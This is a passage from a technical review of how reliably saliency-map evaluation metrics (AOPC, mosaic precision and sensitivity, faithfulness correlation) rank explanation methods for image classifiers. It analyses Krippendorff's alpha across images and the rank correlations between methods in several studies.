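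This does not mean that more steps make a better metric. Each replaced pixel makes the image less like the training images, which may affect the methods in a consistent way unrelated to faithfulness.

#### Random colours

For AOPC-MoRF, random colours cut alpha by more than half after 100 steps. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the random choices add noise. If so, averaging each map's score over several draws of colours should bring alpha back up.

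Another possibility is that random colours change what the metric responds to. Deep Taylor decomposition and edge detection both scored better on AOPC-MoRF with random colours than with the mean colour, which Tomsett and colleagues attribute to random colours destroying edges more effectively. If this brought the weaker methods closer to the stronger ones, their order would flip more often even without extra noise, and averaging over draws would not restore alpha. The 2019 results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

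Tomsett and colleagues say that random colours reduce alpha for F as well. Alpha does fall, from 0.18 to 0.10, when edge detection is included, but it rises from 0.04 to 0.09 without edge detection. These values are so low that the direction of the change hardly matters. The average F of every method was close to zero, and a correlation estimated from 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true correlation is zero. Some of this error is common to all the methods because they share the same 100 pixels, but the rest could easily reorder methods with such similar scores.

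#### The result they could not explain

AOPC-LeRF shows the opposite pattern. Random colours raise its alpha from 0.05 to 0.13 after 20 steps with edge detection included, and from 0.11 to 0.18 after 40 steps. Tomsett and colleagues found this hard to understand, since added randomness should reduce agreement. They mention only these two step counts, but the increase persists up to 100 steps, where alpha rises from 0.24 to 0.28 and the confidence intervals still do not overlap.

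One possible explanation is that replacing pixels with the mean colour changes the network's output too little. The least relevant pixels often lie in large areas of plain colour, and Tomsett and colleagues note elsewhere that setting such areas to the mean removes little useful information. If the output hardly changes for any method, quirks of each image will decide the ranking. Random colours add speckle to the plain areas and disturb the network more, which could separate the methods enough to outweigh the noise. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by checking whether the gaps between the methods' scores are wider with random colours.

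### The effect of an easy baseline

Including edge detection inflates alpha. Suppose a metric ranks four saliency methods at random but always puts edge detection last. Edge detection adds nothing to the differences between images, because its rank never changes. But two random rankings of $n$ methods have an expected sum of squared rank differences of $n(n^2-1)/6$, which is 10 for four methods and 20 for five. The observed disagreement is therefore half of what chance would produce, and alpha is 0.5.

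That is higher than any value in the 2019 study, even though the metric cannot distinguish the four real methods. In general, adding a method that always ranks last to four others changes an alpha of $a$ to $(1+a)/2$. Adding two such baselines, each always in the same one of the last two places, would raise the alpha for four randomly ranked methods from 0 to 0.71.

By the same formula, alpha for AOPC-MoRF would have risen from 0.37 to 0.69 if edge detection had come last on every image. It rose only to 0.48, so edge detection often beat at least one real method. For F with the mean colour, alpha rose from 0.04 to 0.18, when it could have reached 0.52.

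Tomsett and colleagues say that the edge detection baseline raises alpha because the metrics rank it more consistently than the real methods, low on AOPC-MoRF and F and high on AOPC-LeRF. Their figures do not support this for AOPC-LeRF, where including edge detection changes alpha by at most 0.02 and sometimes lowers it. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition had the two best average scores on that metric, so their order may have varied from image to image.

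The AOPC-LeRF results also show the risk of choosing a metric by its alpha. With random colours and all five methods, AOPC-LeRF has a higher alpha than AOPC-MoRF after 100 steps (0.28 against 0.22). Yet its average ranking puts edge detection, which ignores the model, at or near the top. AOPC-LeRF's higher alpha may come partly from repeating this mistake across images.

A baseline is still worth including as a check on validity, but studies should report alpha both with and without it, as Tomsett and colleagues did. The value without the baseline is the relevant one for choosing between real saliency methods.

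### Where the cut-offs come from

Tomsett and colleagues judge their alpha values against a cut-off of 0.65. They note that a low alpha has no strict definition, and they give no source for the number. It is close to 0.667, the lowest value that researchers in content analysis conventionally accept for tentative conclusions; they treat 0.80 as good reliability. Every value in the 2019 study is below all three limits, so its conclusion would be the same under any of them. On another common scale, however, 0.48 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.37 as "fair".

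Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the 0.8 convention to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about practice in content analysis. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the reliability of the coding was below 0.8. The threshold therefore describes only one use of one kind of data. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 a pretty low standard.

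Reidsma and Carletta also show that the kind of disagreement can matter more than the amount. They simulated 3,000 labelled items, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. When the coders' mistakes were random, the network learned to ignore them, and its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy even at low reliability. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. This could happen at a reliability above 0.8 if the real pattern in the data was weak. They measured reliability with Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic related to alpha, and report that alpha gave much the same results.

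For saliency metrics, this is a reason to check whether the disagreement between images has a pattern. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the image's class. Frog images, for example, generally scored better on AOPC-MoRF and F and worse on AOPC-LeRF. They did not report whether the ranking of methods also depended on class. If it did, alpha within each class would be higher than alpha over the whole test set, and a developer could choose a different saliency method for each class.

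An alpha clearly above zero can still be too low to be useful. The lowest value in the 2019 study, 0.04 for F, has a 99.9% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.05, so agreement is almost certainly better than chance but still useless for predicting a ranking. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should instead set a minimum in advance and estimate the probability that the true alpha is below it. In their newspaper example, where alpha was 0.76, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 but 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

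The minimum alpha should depend on how serious a mistake would be. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) call the usual cut-offs largely arbitrary and propose a way to replace them. Three experts timed events in a video, and the average of their 300 measurements served as a reference. Beckler and colleagues then simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different amounts of systematic and random error to the reference, and calculated each one's alpha and percentage error. They used the worst error to expect at each level of alpha to choose a cut-off for their task, which was much stricter than 0.8. All of their newly trained human evaluators scored above 0.9, but one had a relatively high error and failed the new cut-off.

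A developer could set a cut-off for saliency metrics in a similar way. With two methods, they could read it from the table of majorities above. If they can accept the metric favouring the method that usually loses on one image in ten, they need an alpha of 0.64; if they can accept one in four, they need only 0.25. With more methods, they would need a simulation to find how often the usual winner loses at each level of alpha. Such a cut-off is a standard for how well the metric's ranking carries over to new images, not for how often the ranking is right.

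### Whether rules for human coders suit images

The cut-offs assume that disagreement is a fault. This is reasonable in content analysis because of how researchers collect the data. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff requires that coders apply the same written instructions to the same material, work independently, and be replaceable by others with similar qualifications.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) uses alpha in this setting. The study gave 46 language models the same 150 synthetic interviews with refugees and compared the needs each model identified with those in a human-coded reference. If a model and the reference assign different needs to the same interview, something needs fixing, because either the model or the human coders misread the interview or the instructions are unclear.

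Images, treated as raters, meet some of Krippendorff's conditions. The metric's formula is the same for every image and serves as a fixed set of instructions. One image's scores do not affect another's, and any image from the test set could replace another. But raters should all score the same material, and each image has its own maps, so alpha also counts real differences in the maps' quality as disagreement.

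The saliency methods also fit poorly as units. Hayes and Krippendorff require units that are independent and drawn at random, or nearly so, from the population of interest. The methods in the 2019 study were not a random sample, and nobody has defined a population of saliency methods from which to draw one. Many of the methods also share mathematical foundations. If two of them produce nearly identical maps, their order will be close to arbitrary on every image, and alpha will fall even if the metric is sound. Alpha also ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a swap between 0.500 and 0.501 counts as much as one between 0.1 and 0.9.

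For these reasons, an alpha of 0.48 or 0.13 does not measure a metric's error, and comparing it with 0.667 or 0.80 does not show whether the metric is good enough. It does answer the developer's original question by showing that, on this network, the order of the methods on one image was a poor guide to their order on the next, whether because the metrics were noisy or because no method was the most faithful on every image.

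## Why agreement between images differs from study to study

In the 2019 study, alpha was at most 0.48, but that study covered one small network and one dataset. Three later studies of image classifiers calculated the same statistic, again with images as the raters, and got values from 0.07 to 0.98.

Gevaert and colleagues ran the broadest of the three studies. They scored 14 saliency methods with 13 kinds of metric on eight datasets, which ranged from 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits to 224-by-224-pixel photos. They trained a small convolutional network for the simplest images and used versions of ResNet, a common family of convolutional networks, for the rest. From each dataset they took 256 images that the network classified correctly.

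In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère tried to raise alpha by training the network differently. They compared 12 saliency methods on ResNet-50 using eight metrics, most of them variants of deletion and insertion. They used 100 to 200 images from each of five datasets, which covered birds, cars, aircraft, bowels and human embryos.

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber evaluated saliency maps without perturbing images. They joined photos into mosaics and checked whether each map pointed to the right photos. They compared eight saliency methods on two networks, ResNet50 and the shallower VGG11.

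### How different the methods are

Alpha rises when the methods' average scores are further apart, and falls when the gaps between their scores vary more from image to image. Two methods are enough to show how strong this effect is. Suppose method A's lead over method B is normally distributed across images, with a mean of $d$ standard deviations. Then A ranks first on a fraction $p = \Phi(d)$ of the images, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and alpha is $(2p-1)^2$ by the two-method formula.

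| Average lead, in standard deviations | Images that rank A first | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.91 |

Doubling the lead from 0.5 to 1 triples alpha, even if the metric is just as noisy. So a study can get a higher alpha just by comparing a more varied set of methods.

*LogiStory* (2026) reports this effect with human raters. Thirty people judged picture stories from eight image-generation methods on four qualities, and alpha was between 0.60 and 0.82. Alpha was between 0.84 and 0.94 for a more varied subset of four methods. The full set included two methods whose pictures looked much alike.

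Sets of saliency methods often contain closely related methods. Gevaert and colleagues included both DeepLIFT, which explains an output by comparing the input with a reference image, and Deep SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images. On ImageNet, Deep SHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. If these were the only two methods compared, those win rates would give an alpha between 0.04 and 0.36. The two methods were closer on CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT won on most images of handwritten digits.

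Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, which studies maps that show which features make a network uncertain. They measured ranking consistency as the average Spearman correlation between samples, which is almost the same as alpha. Their highest value, on chemical measurements of wine, was 0.86, for a metric that compares each map with a theoretical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network. Maps based on LIME and SHAP averaged between 0.00 and 0.16 on this metric, while the others averaged between 0.69 and 0.98.

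A gap that wide produces agreement almost by itself. The study combined five explanation methods with two ways of estimating uncertainty, and four of the ten combinations were based on LIME or SHAP. If a metric always ranked those four below the other six but ordered each group at random, the average correlation would be 0.73. Most of the 0.86 could therefore come from separating the two groups.

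### What the metric responds to

Gevaert and colleagues changed the metric while keeping the methods, networks and images fixed, so their comparison isolates the metric's effect. Most metrics had low alphas. No group of metrics was best on every dataset, but both versions of insertion had low alphas on nearly all of them. One possible reason is that the first few pixels on insertion's blank canvas look nothing like a training image, so the network's output may be erratic whichever method ranked those pixels highest.

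Impact Coverage, which does not remove pixels, had the highest alphas. It pastes an adversarial patch, a small picture designed to change the network's prediction, onto a photo and measures how much the patch overlaps with the map's top-ranked pixels. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores whole regions, clearly beat the other methods on this metric. Both produce coarse maps with large, compact areas of high relevance, while gradient-based maps tend to be scattered. A compact area covers a compact patch more easily, so some of the metric's consistency may come from the shape of the maps.

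Working with regions also helped in Sensitivity-n, a test that removes random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total relevance with the change in output. Gevaert and colleagues built a version that removes random groups of regions instead, and its alpha was higher on large photos. Both versions try only 100 groups per image. A 224 by 224 photo has about 50,000 pixels but far fewer regions, so 100 groups represent the regions much better.

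In the 2019 study, random colours sharply lowered alpha for AOPC-MoRF, but Gevaert and colleagues found similar alphas whether they replaced pixels with the dataset mean, a blur or random values. Their random values were milder because they rescaled the data to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then drew replacements between 0 and 1, which kept every replacement within one standard deviation of the mean. They also measured the network's raw class scores instead of probabilities. Raw scores can keep changing when a probability is stuck near 1, which may have made the rankings less sensitive to small disturbances.

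### Easy and hard images

For most metrics, Gevaert and colleagues got their highest alphas on the two simplest datasets, which contain greyscale images of digits and clothing. But alpha was not consistently lower for images of 224 by 224 pixels than for those of 32 by 32, so image size alone does not explain the difference.

Fresz and colleagues varied the difficulty more directly. Each of their mosaics is a two-by-two grid with two photos of a target class and two photos of other classes. They assume that evidence for the target class is mostly in the target photos. A good map should then put positive relevance on those photos and negative relevance on the others, which gives four totals:

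| | Positive relevance | Negative relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of the target class | True positive (tp) | False negative (fn) |
| Other photos | False positive (fp) | True negative (tn) |

Each total adds up the size of the relevance scores, and the totals go into formulas that normally evaluate classifiers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp+fp}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{tp}{tp+fn}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

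Suppose a map puts 6 units of positive relevance and 1 unit of negative relevance on the target photos, and 2 positive units and 1 negative unit on the others. Its precision is 6/8 (0.75), its sensitivity is 6/7 (0.86), and its specificity is 1/3 (0.33). Accuracy is the correct share of all relevance, here 7/10, and the F1 score combines precision and sensitivity.

Fresz and colleagues made 200 mosaics of cats and sports cars and 200 of two similar breeds of mountain dog. They also used 10,000 mosaics that cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They could compare all eight methods on precision. With ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 on cats and cars, 0.71 on ImageNet and 0.25 on the dogs. With VGG11, it was 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14.

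The other metrics need negative relevance, which only four of the methods produce. One is SHAP. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, much as deep Taylor decomposition does. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the real one. B-cos is a specially built network that supplies its own maps, so including it means comparing networks as well as methods. The alphas for these four were:

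| Metric | ResNet50: cats and cars | ResNet50: ImageNet | ResNet50: dogs | VGG11: cats and cars | VGG11: ImageNet | VGG11: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

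Fresz and colleagues call the ImageNet results consistent, citing the ResNet50 range of 0.49 to 0.85. Under the 0.65 cut-off that Tomsett and colleagues used, precision and specificity would fail on ResNet50, and every measure except specificity would fail on VGG11. Still, most of these values are higher than any in the 2019 study. The methods, networks and images changed along with the metric, so the higher values don't show that mosaics are a better test than AOPC.

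Fresz and colleagues also conclude that alpha is higher on easier datasets. This is true of precision and accuracy on both networks, and of F1 on ResNet50. But sensitivity on both networks and specificity on ResNet50 had their highest alphas on the dataset of similar dogs, where the researchers had expected the scores to be close to random.

### A reliable ranking of the wrong property

The dog results make sense if sensitivity and specificity mainly measured how often each method gives negative relevance. Suppose a method responds to both breeds in the same way and spreads its relevance equally over all four photos. Let $q$ be the share of its relevance that is positive. On the target photos, a share $q$ counts as true positive and $1-q$ as false negative, so sensitivity is $q$. On the other photos, $1-q$ counts as true negative and $q$ as false positive, so specificity is $1-q$. Precision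 and accuracy are both 0.5 for any $q$, and F1 is $2q/(2q+1)$.

For four imaginary methods, none of which can tell the breeds apart, the scores would be:

| Positive share, q | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

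If each method's $q$ is stable from mosaic to mosaic, alpha should be near 1 for sensitivity and specificity. It should be lower for F1, because the methods' scores are closer together and small variations can reorder them. It should be lowest for precision and accuracy, where only chance separates the methods. The measured alphas follow this pattern on both networks. On ResNet50 they are 0.98 for sensitivity, 0.96 for specificity, 0.67 for F1, 0.35 for accuracy and 0.24 for precision.

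Other observations by Fresz and colleagues support this explanation. B-cos gave hardly any negative relevance, and its specificity was close to 0 on every dataset. Integrated gradients gave a balanced mixture of positive and negative relevance and scored near 0.5 on most metrics. The imbalance towards positive relevance was also greater when the classes were hard to distinguish. The explanation is still an inference, because Fresz and colleagues do not list $q$ for each method. Anyone with the maps could test it by checking whether $q$ and sensitivity rank the methods in the same order on each mosaic.

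If the explanation is right, sensitivity on the dogs is close to the alphabetical metric described earlier. It ranks the methods with almost perfect consistency, but by a property that has little to do with where they place relevance. Specificity would rank them just as consistently in the reverse order, so a developer could get opposite recommendations from two highly reliable metrics.

The fault may lie in the mosaics rather than the maps. ResNet50's top prediction was one of the two breeds on 91% of the dog mosaics, and features of either breed may well raise the network's score for the other. A faithful map would then put positive relevance on all four photos, and the mosaic test would wrongly penalise it. The problem may also affect ImageNet, since B-cos had the same near-zero specificity there. Sensitivity has the highest ResNet50 alpha on ImageNet, 0.85, but is also one of the metrics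 most exposed to this problem.

### The network

ResNet50 gave higher alphas than VGG11 in most of these comparisons, with the same methods and mosaics. The main exception is specificity on ImageNet, where VGG11 reached 0.67 and ResNet50 reached 0.49. The ranking of the methods also changed with the network. LIME had the best average precision on ResNet50 but the fifth-best on VGG11.

Smaller changes to a network seem to matter less. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared saved versions of one ResNet-18 from different stages of training. The ranking of saliency methods by average score stayed largely the same and settled quickly as training converged.

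Newer architectures differ more. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 saliency methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet photos, using ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and use attention to combine information between them. For a metric that checks whether the map's highest point falls on the object, the average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, but only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and a transformer with a simplified form of attention.

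This is almost the same calculation as alpha, with networks as the raters instead of images. Nishankar and colleagues give the average correlation only for the localisation metric, but it can be recovered for the others from their Friedman tests, which check whether the methods' average ranks differ by more than chance. With $m$ networks, $n$ methods and a test statistic of $\chi^2$, the average correlation is

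$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(n-1) - 1}{m-1}$$

The tests covered 11 methods and eight networks. For localisation, $\chi^2$ was 34.6, which gives (3.46 − 1)/7, or 0.35, the same as the published figure. The full results are:

| Metric | What it scores | Average correlation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | 0.74 |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the map changes when the input changes slightly | 0.38 |
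| Localisation | Whether the highest point is on the object | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Correlation of relevance with output change, in steps of 448 pixels | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | The same for random groups of 224 pixels | −0.02 |

The networks agreed most on sparseness and least on the two faithfulness metrics. Sparseness describes the form of a map and does not test whether the map is faithful. Nishankar and colleagues warn that sparseness partly reflects the resolution at which each method works.

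The study's faithfulness correlation, which, unlike F, removes groups of pixels, may have failed because each image's score came from only 20 random groups. If relevance and output change were unrelated, a correlation from 20 points would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The scores had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across images and averages near zero, so they look like pure sampling noise. Using more groups per image might reveal differences that 20 groups are too few to show.

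*DocXEval* (2026) found a similar problem in models that read documents as both text and images. Two of its faithfulness metrics showed no statistically significant difference between the saliency methods. So low agreement also occurs outside the older convolutional networks that most of the alpha studies used.

### Retraining the network to raise alpha

Gomez and Mouchère suspected that the unfamiliarity of perturbed images keeps alpha low. They tried three changes to the training:

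- Perturbed images: they added images with masked or blurred regions, similar to those the metrics create.
- Adversarial images: they added images with tiny changes calculated to mislead the network.
- Focal loss: they replaced the usual training objective, $-\log p$, with $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\gamma = 2$, an image at $p = 0.5$ keeps a quarter of its usual loss, while one at $p = 0.99$ keeps only a ten-thousandth. This gives the network less reason to become overconfident.

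ResNet-50 was trained on each dataset with every combination of these changes. Their effect on alpha depended heavily on the metric. On the Stanford Cars dataset, perturbed images plus focal loss raised alpha from 0.071 to 0.360 for a metric that hides the regions a map marks as important. The same training lowered alpha from 0.606 to 0.496 for a metric that hides the unimportant regions. Perhaps the retrained network can recognise a car whenever its important parts are visible, which would leave less difference between the saliency methods on the second metric.

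Averaged over all metrics and datasets, the gains in alpha for the full set of 12 methods were small. All three changes together raised alpha by 0.08, perturbed images alone by 0.06 and focal loss alone by 0.03. Adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.01, possibly because they made the network worse at classifying masked images on all five datasets. On Stanford Cars, for example, accuracy on masked images fell from 56.4% to 44.5%.

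Another experiment on Stanford Cars supports the idea that unfamiliar images are part of the problem. Gomez and Mouchère gradually increased the weight of the perturbed images in training. For several metrics that blur the image, alpha was close to its final value at a tenth of the full weight, while for two that black out regions, it rose steadily up to the full weight. The researchers suggest that the network learns to handle blurred images more easily because they keep more of the original information.

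Their significance tests are much too likely to come out significant. For each network, they resampled the test images 5,000 times (bootstrapping) and calculated alpha each time. They then compared the two sets of 5,000 alphas with standard tests, as if each alpha were a new observation. But the resamples all come from the same 100 to 200 images, so drawing more of them can make a difference look more significant without adding any evidence.

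Suppose alpha has a standard error of 0.03 for each of two networks, and the networks' alphas differ by 0.005. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.042, so a difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. Treating 5,000 resamples as data divides that standard error by about 71, to 0.0006, which makes the same difference appear to be more than eight standard errors. A sound test would calculate the difference in alpha on each resample and check whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero. A rise from 0.071 to 0.360 would very probably pass this test, but many small changes might not. Resampling images also cannot measure how much alpha would vary if the researchers retrained the same network from a different starting point.

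As with ROAR, a reliable ranking of saliency methods for the retrained network may not apply to the original, which is the one the developer wanted to explain. Gomez and Mouchère at least score the retrained network's own maps, which ROAR does not.

A developer can avoid the mismatch by deploying the retrained network, but with all three changes, accuracy on normal images fell on every dataset, by 1.8 percentage points on Stanford Cars and by 6.6 on the bird photos. Training also takes longer, because each step processes up to four batches of images instead of one.

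### How many images it takes to find the winner

With higher agreement between images, a benchmark should need fewer images to find the best method. Gomez and Mouchère tested this by counting the images on which each method ranked first and naming the method with the highest count the winner. They then estimated the smallest sample of images that would produce the same winner with at least 95% probability.

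The number of images needed to identify the better of two saliency methods depends on how often that method ranks first. If it ranks first on 60% of images, it takes about 65 images to have a 95% chance that it ranks first on most of them. If it ranks first on 80%, seven images are enough. One example used a deletion metric and bird photos to evaluate methods including RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. Training with perturbed images and focal loss raised the share of images on which RISE ranked first from about 60% to more than 80%.

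That example is not typical. These are the average results for RISE and three other methods that work by perturbing the image, with the samples given as a share of the full test set of 100 to 200 images:

| Training | Change in alpha | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images and focal loss | −0.01 | 54.8% |
| Adversarial images | −0.01 | 55.6% |
| Normal | 0 | 70.0% |
| Focal loss | +0.02 | 67.1% |
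| Perturbed and adversarial images | +0.05 | 73.4% |
| All three | +0.06 | 64.1% |
| Perturbed images | +0.09 | 82.8% |
| Perturbed images and focal loss | +0.11 | 75.6% |

The networks with higher alphas tended to need more images. The rank correlation between the two is 0.81. For other groups of methods, it is 0.74 for four related to Grad-CAM, 0.83 for four based on gradients, and −0.14 for a mixed group of three. The best combination of changes for each group reduced the number of images, but Gomez and Mouchère say this of their changes in general. In the gradient group, six of the seven combinations increased the number.

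This can happen because alpha measures agreement on the whole ranking, while the sample size needed to identify the best method depends on how far apart the top methods are. Suppose a metric always ranks two of four methods third and fourth, but ranks the other two in random order. Alpha would be 0.9, yet no sample would reliably identify a best method, because neither of the top two is ahead. Retraining could similarly raise alpha by making the lower ranks more consistent while bringing the top methods closer together.

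The estimates of sample size are also rough. The calculation draws images with replacement, so even a sample as large as the full test set has some chance of giving a different winner. A developer reducing a fixed benchmark would draw without replacement and need fewer images. The estimates are also for reproducing the winner on the full set of 100 to 200 images, which may be the wrong choice for new images if the leading methods are close.

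## Whether saliency methods agree on which images score well

A low score for a saliency map may mean that the method failed on that image, or that the image is hard for any method to explain. To find hard images, a developer can score several methods' maps of each image and look for images where all the scores are low. Inter-method reliability measures how consistently the methods' scores rise and fall together across images.

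### Computing the correlation

For a given metric, let $\rho_{ab}$ be Spearman's rho between the image rankings under saliency methods $a$ and $b$. With $k$ methods, inter-method reliability is the average over all pairs:

$$\bar\rho_{\text{methods}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho_{ab}$$

Four methods make six pairs, and adding an edge-detection baseline makes ten. In the following example, one metric scores three methods on five images.

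| | A | B | C | Order of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A, B, C |
| Image 2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 | C, B, A |
| Image 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | A, C, B |
| Image 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | B, C, A |
| Image 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | C, A, B |

Methods A and B rank the five images identically, so their rho is 1. Method C swaps images 1 and 2, so two of its ranks differ from theirs by one place each. Its rho with A and with B is therefore 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24), or 0.9, and the average over the three pairs is 0.93. Yet the order of the methods is different on every image, and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.12.

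Adding 0.2 to all of A's scores would make A the best method on every image without changing rho. Adding 0.2 to all three scores on image 5 would change rho but not alpha, because the methods would keep the same ranking on that image. Shanklin and colleagues use the same fact when they compare metrics, since shifting all the scores for one input, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking of its explanations. Anything that raises every method's score on an image without changing their order can therefore have a large effect on rho but doesn't affect alpha.

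### The 2019 results

Excluding edge detection, Tomsett and colleagues found average correlations between methods of 0.47 to 0.67 for AOPC-MoRF and 0.13 to 0.18 for F. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two methods would agree on which of two random images scored higher about 66% to 74% of the time for AOPC-MoRF and 54% to 56% for F, compared with 50% for guessing.

The highest value, 0.67, came from AOPC-MoRF after 100 steps with the mean colour. Alpha was 0.37 under the same settings. Both numbers are effectively average rank correlations computed from the same table of scores, so on this network the ranking of images was considerably more consistent across methods than the ranking of methods was across images.

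Edge detection lowered the average correlation, although it had raised alpha for the same metric. Tomsett and colleagues expected the lower correlation because edge detection ignores the model. Changing the replacement colour affected the correlation much less than it had affected alpha, probably because scores differ more between images than between methods. Noise from random colours could then reorder the methods on an image without much changing the order of the images.

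The low values for F are hard to interpret because sampling noise in each score could hide a real correlation between the scores.

An average can also hide large differences between pairs. If two of the four methods produced almost the same maps and their scores correlated at 0.95, the other five pairs would need to average only 0.37 for the overall average to reach 0.47, the bottom of the AOPC-MoRF range. Tomsett and colleagues report only the averages, so their results do not show whether all the methods agreed moderately or a few agreed closely.

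### Cats, cars and similar dogs

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* gives correlations for individual pairs of methods on the mosaics of four photos described earlier. The metric is precision, the share of a map's positive relevance that falls on photos of the target class. With ResNet50, some pairs had correlations near 1 on mosaics of two similar dog breeds. On mosaics of cats and sports cars, the highest correlation was 0.54, most were close to zero, and a few were negative.

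Alpha for precision showed the opposite pattern, at 0.25 on the dogs and 0.88 on the cats and cars. So the two kinds of reliability can diverge in real data as well as in invented examples.

Fresz and colleagues conclude from the correlations that the methods tend to succeed on different images, but some fail on the same ones. They suggest that the methods do well or badly on the same dog mosaics because most of these are hard for the network, while a few show clear differences between the breeds. They see no such pattern for cats and cars, and conclude that in realistic applications the difficulty depends more on the method than on the image.

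A correlation near 1 means that two methods do better and worse on the same mosaics, but it could be just as high if both did well overall. The methods' low average precision on the dogs is the evidence that they fail together. The closest agreement was also between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a modified version that uses the same layer of the network, so it is weak evidence about unrelated methods. This similarity cannot fully explain the agreement, though, because the correlation between the same two methods was only 0.54 on cats and cars.

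The photos may explain the rest. Suppose the network responds to both breeds in the same way, and every method puts relevance wherever a dog is large and clearly visible. If the target photos contain 60% of the visible dog area in a mosaic, precision is about 0.6 for every method, and if they contain 40%, it is about 0.4. The methods' scores would then rise and fall together because of how the photographers framed the dogs. This is an inference, but anyone with the mosaics could test it by computing maps for the other breed too. If a method's map is the same for both breeds, its two precision scores must add up to 1.

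The low correlations on cats and cars also have more than one possible cause. If a method does well on nearly all the easy mosaics, its scores will be close together, and small quirks will determine how the mosaics rank. Two methods could then have a correlation near zero even with no important difference in which mosaics are hard for each.

### What a high correlation could mean

A high correlation would be useful because low scores from one method would predict low scores from the others, so a developer could flag those images and warn users not to rely on any saliency map of them. Some images may well be hard for every method, for example when the prediction depends on a combination of features and any way of dividing the credit among them is partly arbitrary.

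AOPC can also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the maps. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 1, which drops to 0.1 and stays there once any single pixel is replaced. After 100 steps, AOPC-MoRF is 100 × 0.9/101, or 0.89, for every possible map, so every saliency method appears to explain this image very well, as would a random ordering of the pixels.

Real predictions can be similarly fragile, though less so. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photos and found that ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions even when they removed the least relevant patches first. In one example, the network stopped recognising a flatworm whichever patches they removed. The labels it predicted instead included "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", which seem to match the pattern of black squares.

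They then compared four sets of LIME-style maps by removing the top-ranked patches. One set explained the ResNet, one explained a copy trained from a different random starting point, one explained a vision transformer, and one was random. Removing the patches changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate for all four sets, so the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

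The vision transformer behaved differently because Jain and colleagues could leave patches out of its input instead of painting them black. Its predictions then changed fastest when they removed patches according to its own maps, and few changed when they used random maps. Using a transformer doesn't prevent the problem if the experimenter still uses black patches. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) reports that a transformer trained on brain scans switched from "tumour" to "healthy" when the researchers masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible.

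Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that none of the existing replacement values they tested both removed the information in an image and kept the result reasonably familiar to the network. They designed a replacement for each network that improves the trade-off between the two.

Fragility can raise inter-method reliability only if some images are more fragile than others. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) illustrates such a difference with two inputs whose explanations get the same raw score on a pixel-removal metric. That score is better than the scores of most alternative explanations for one input, but only average for the other.

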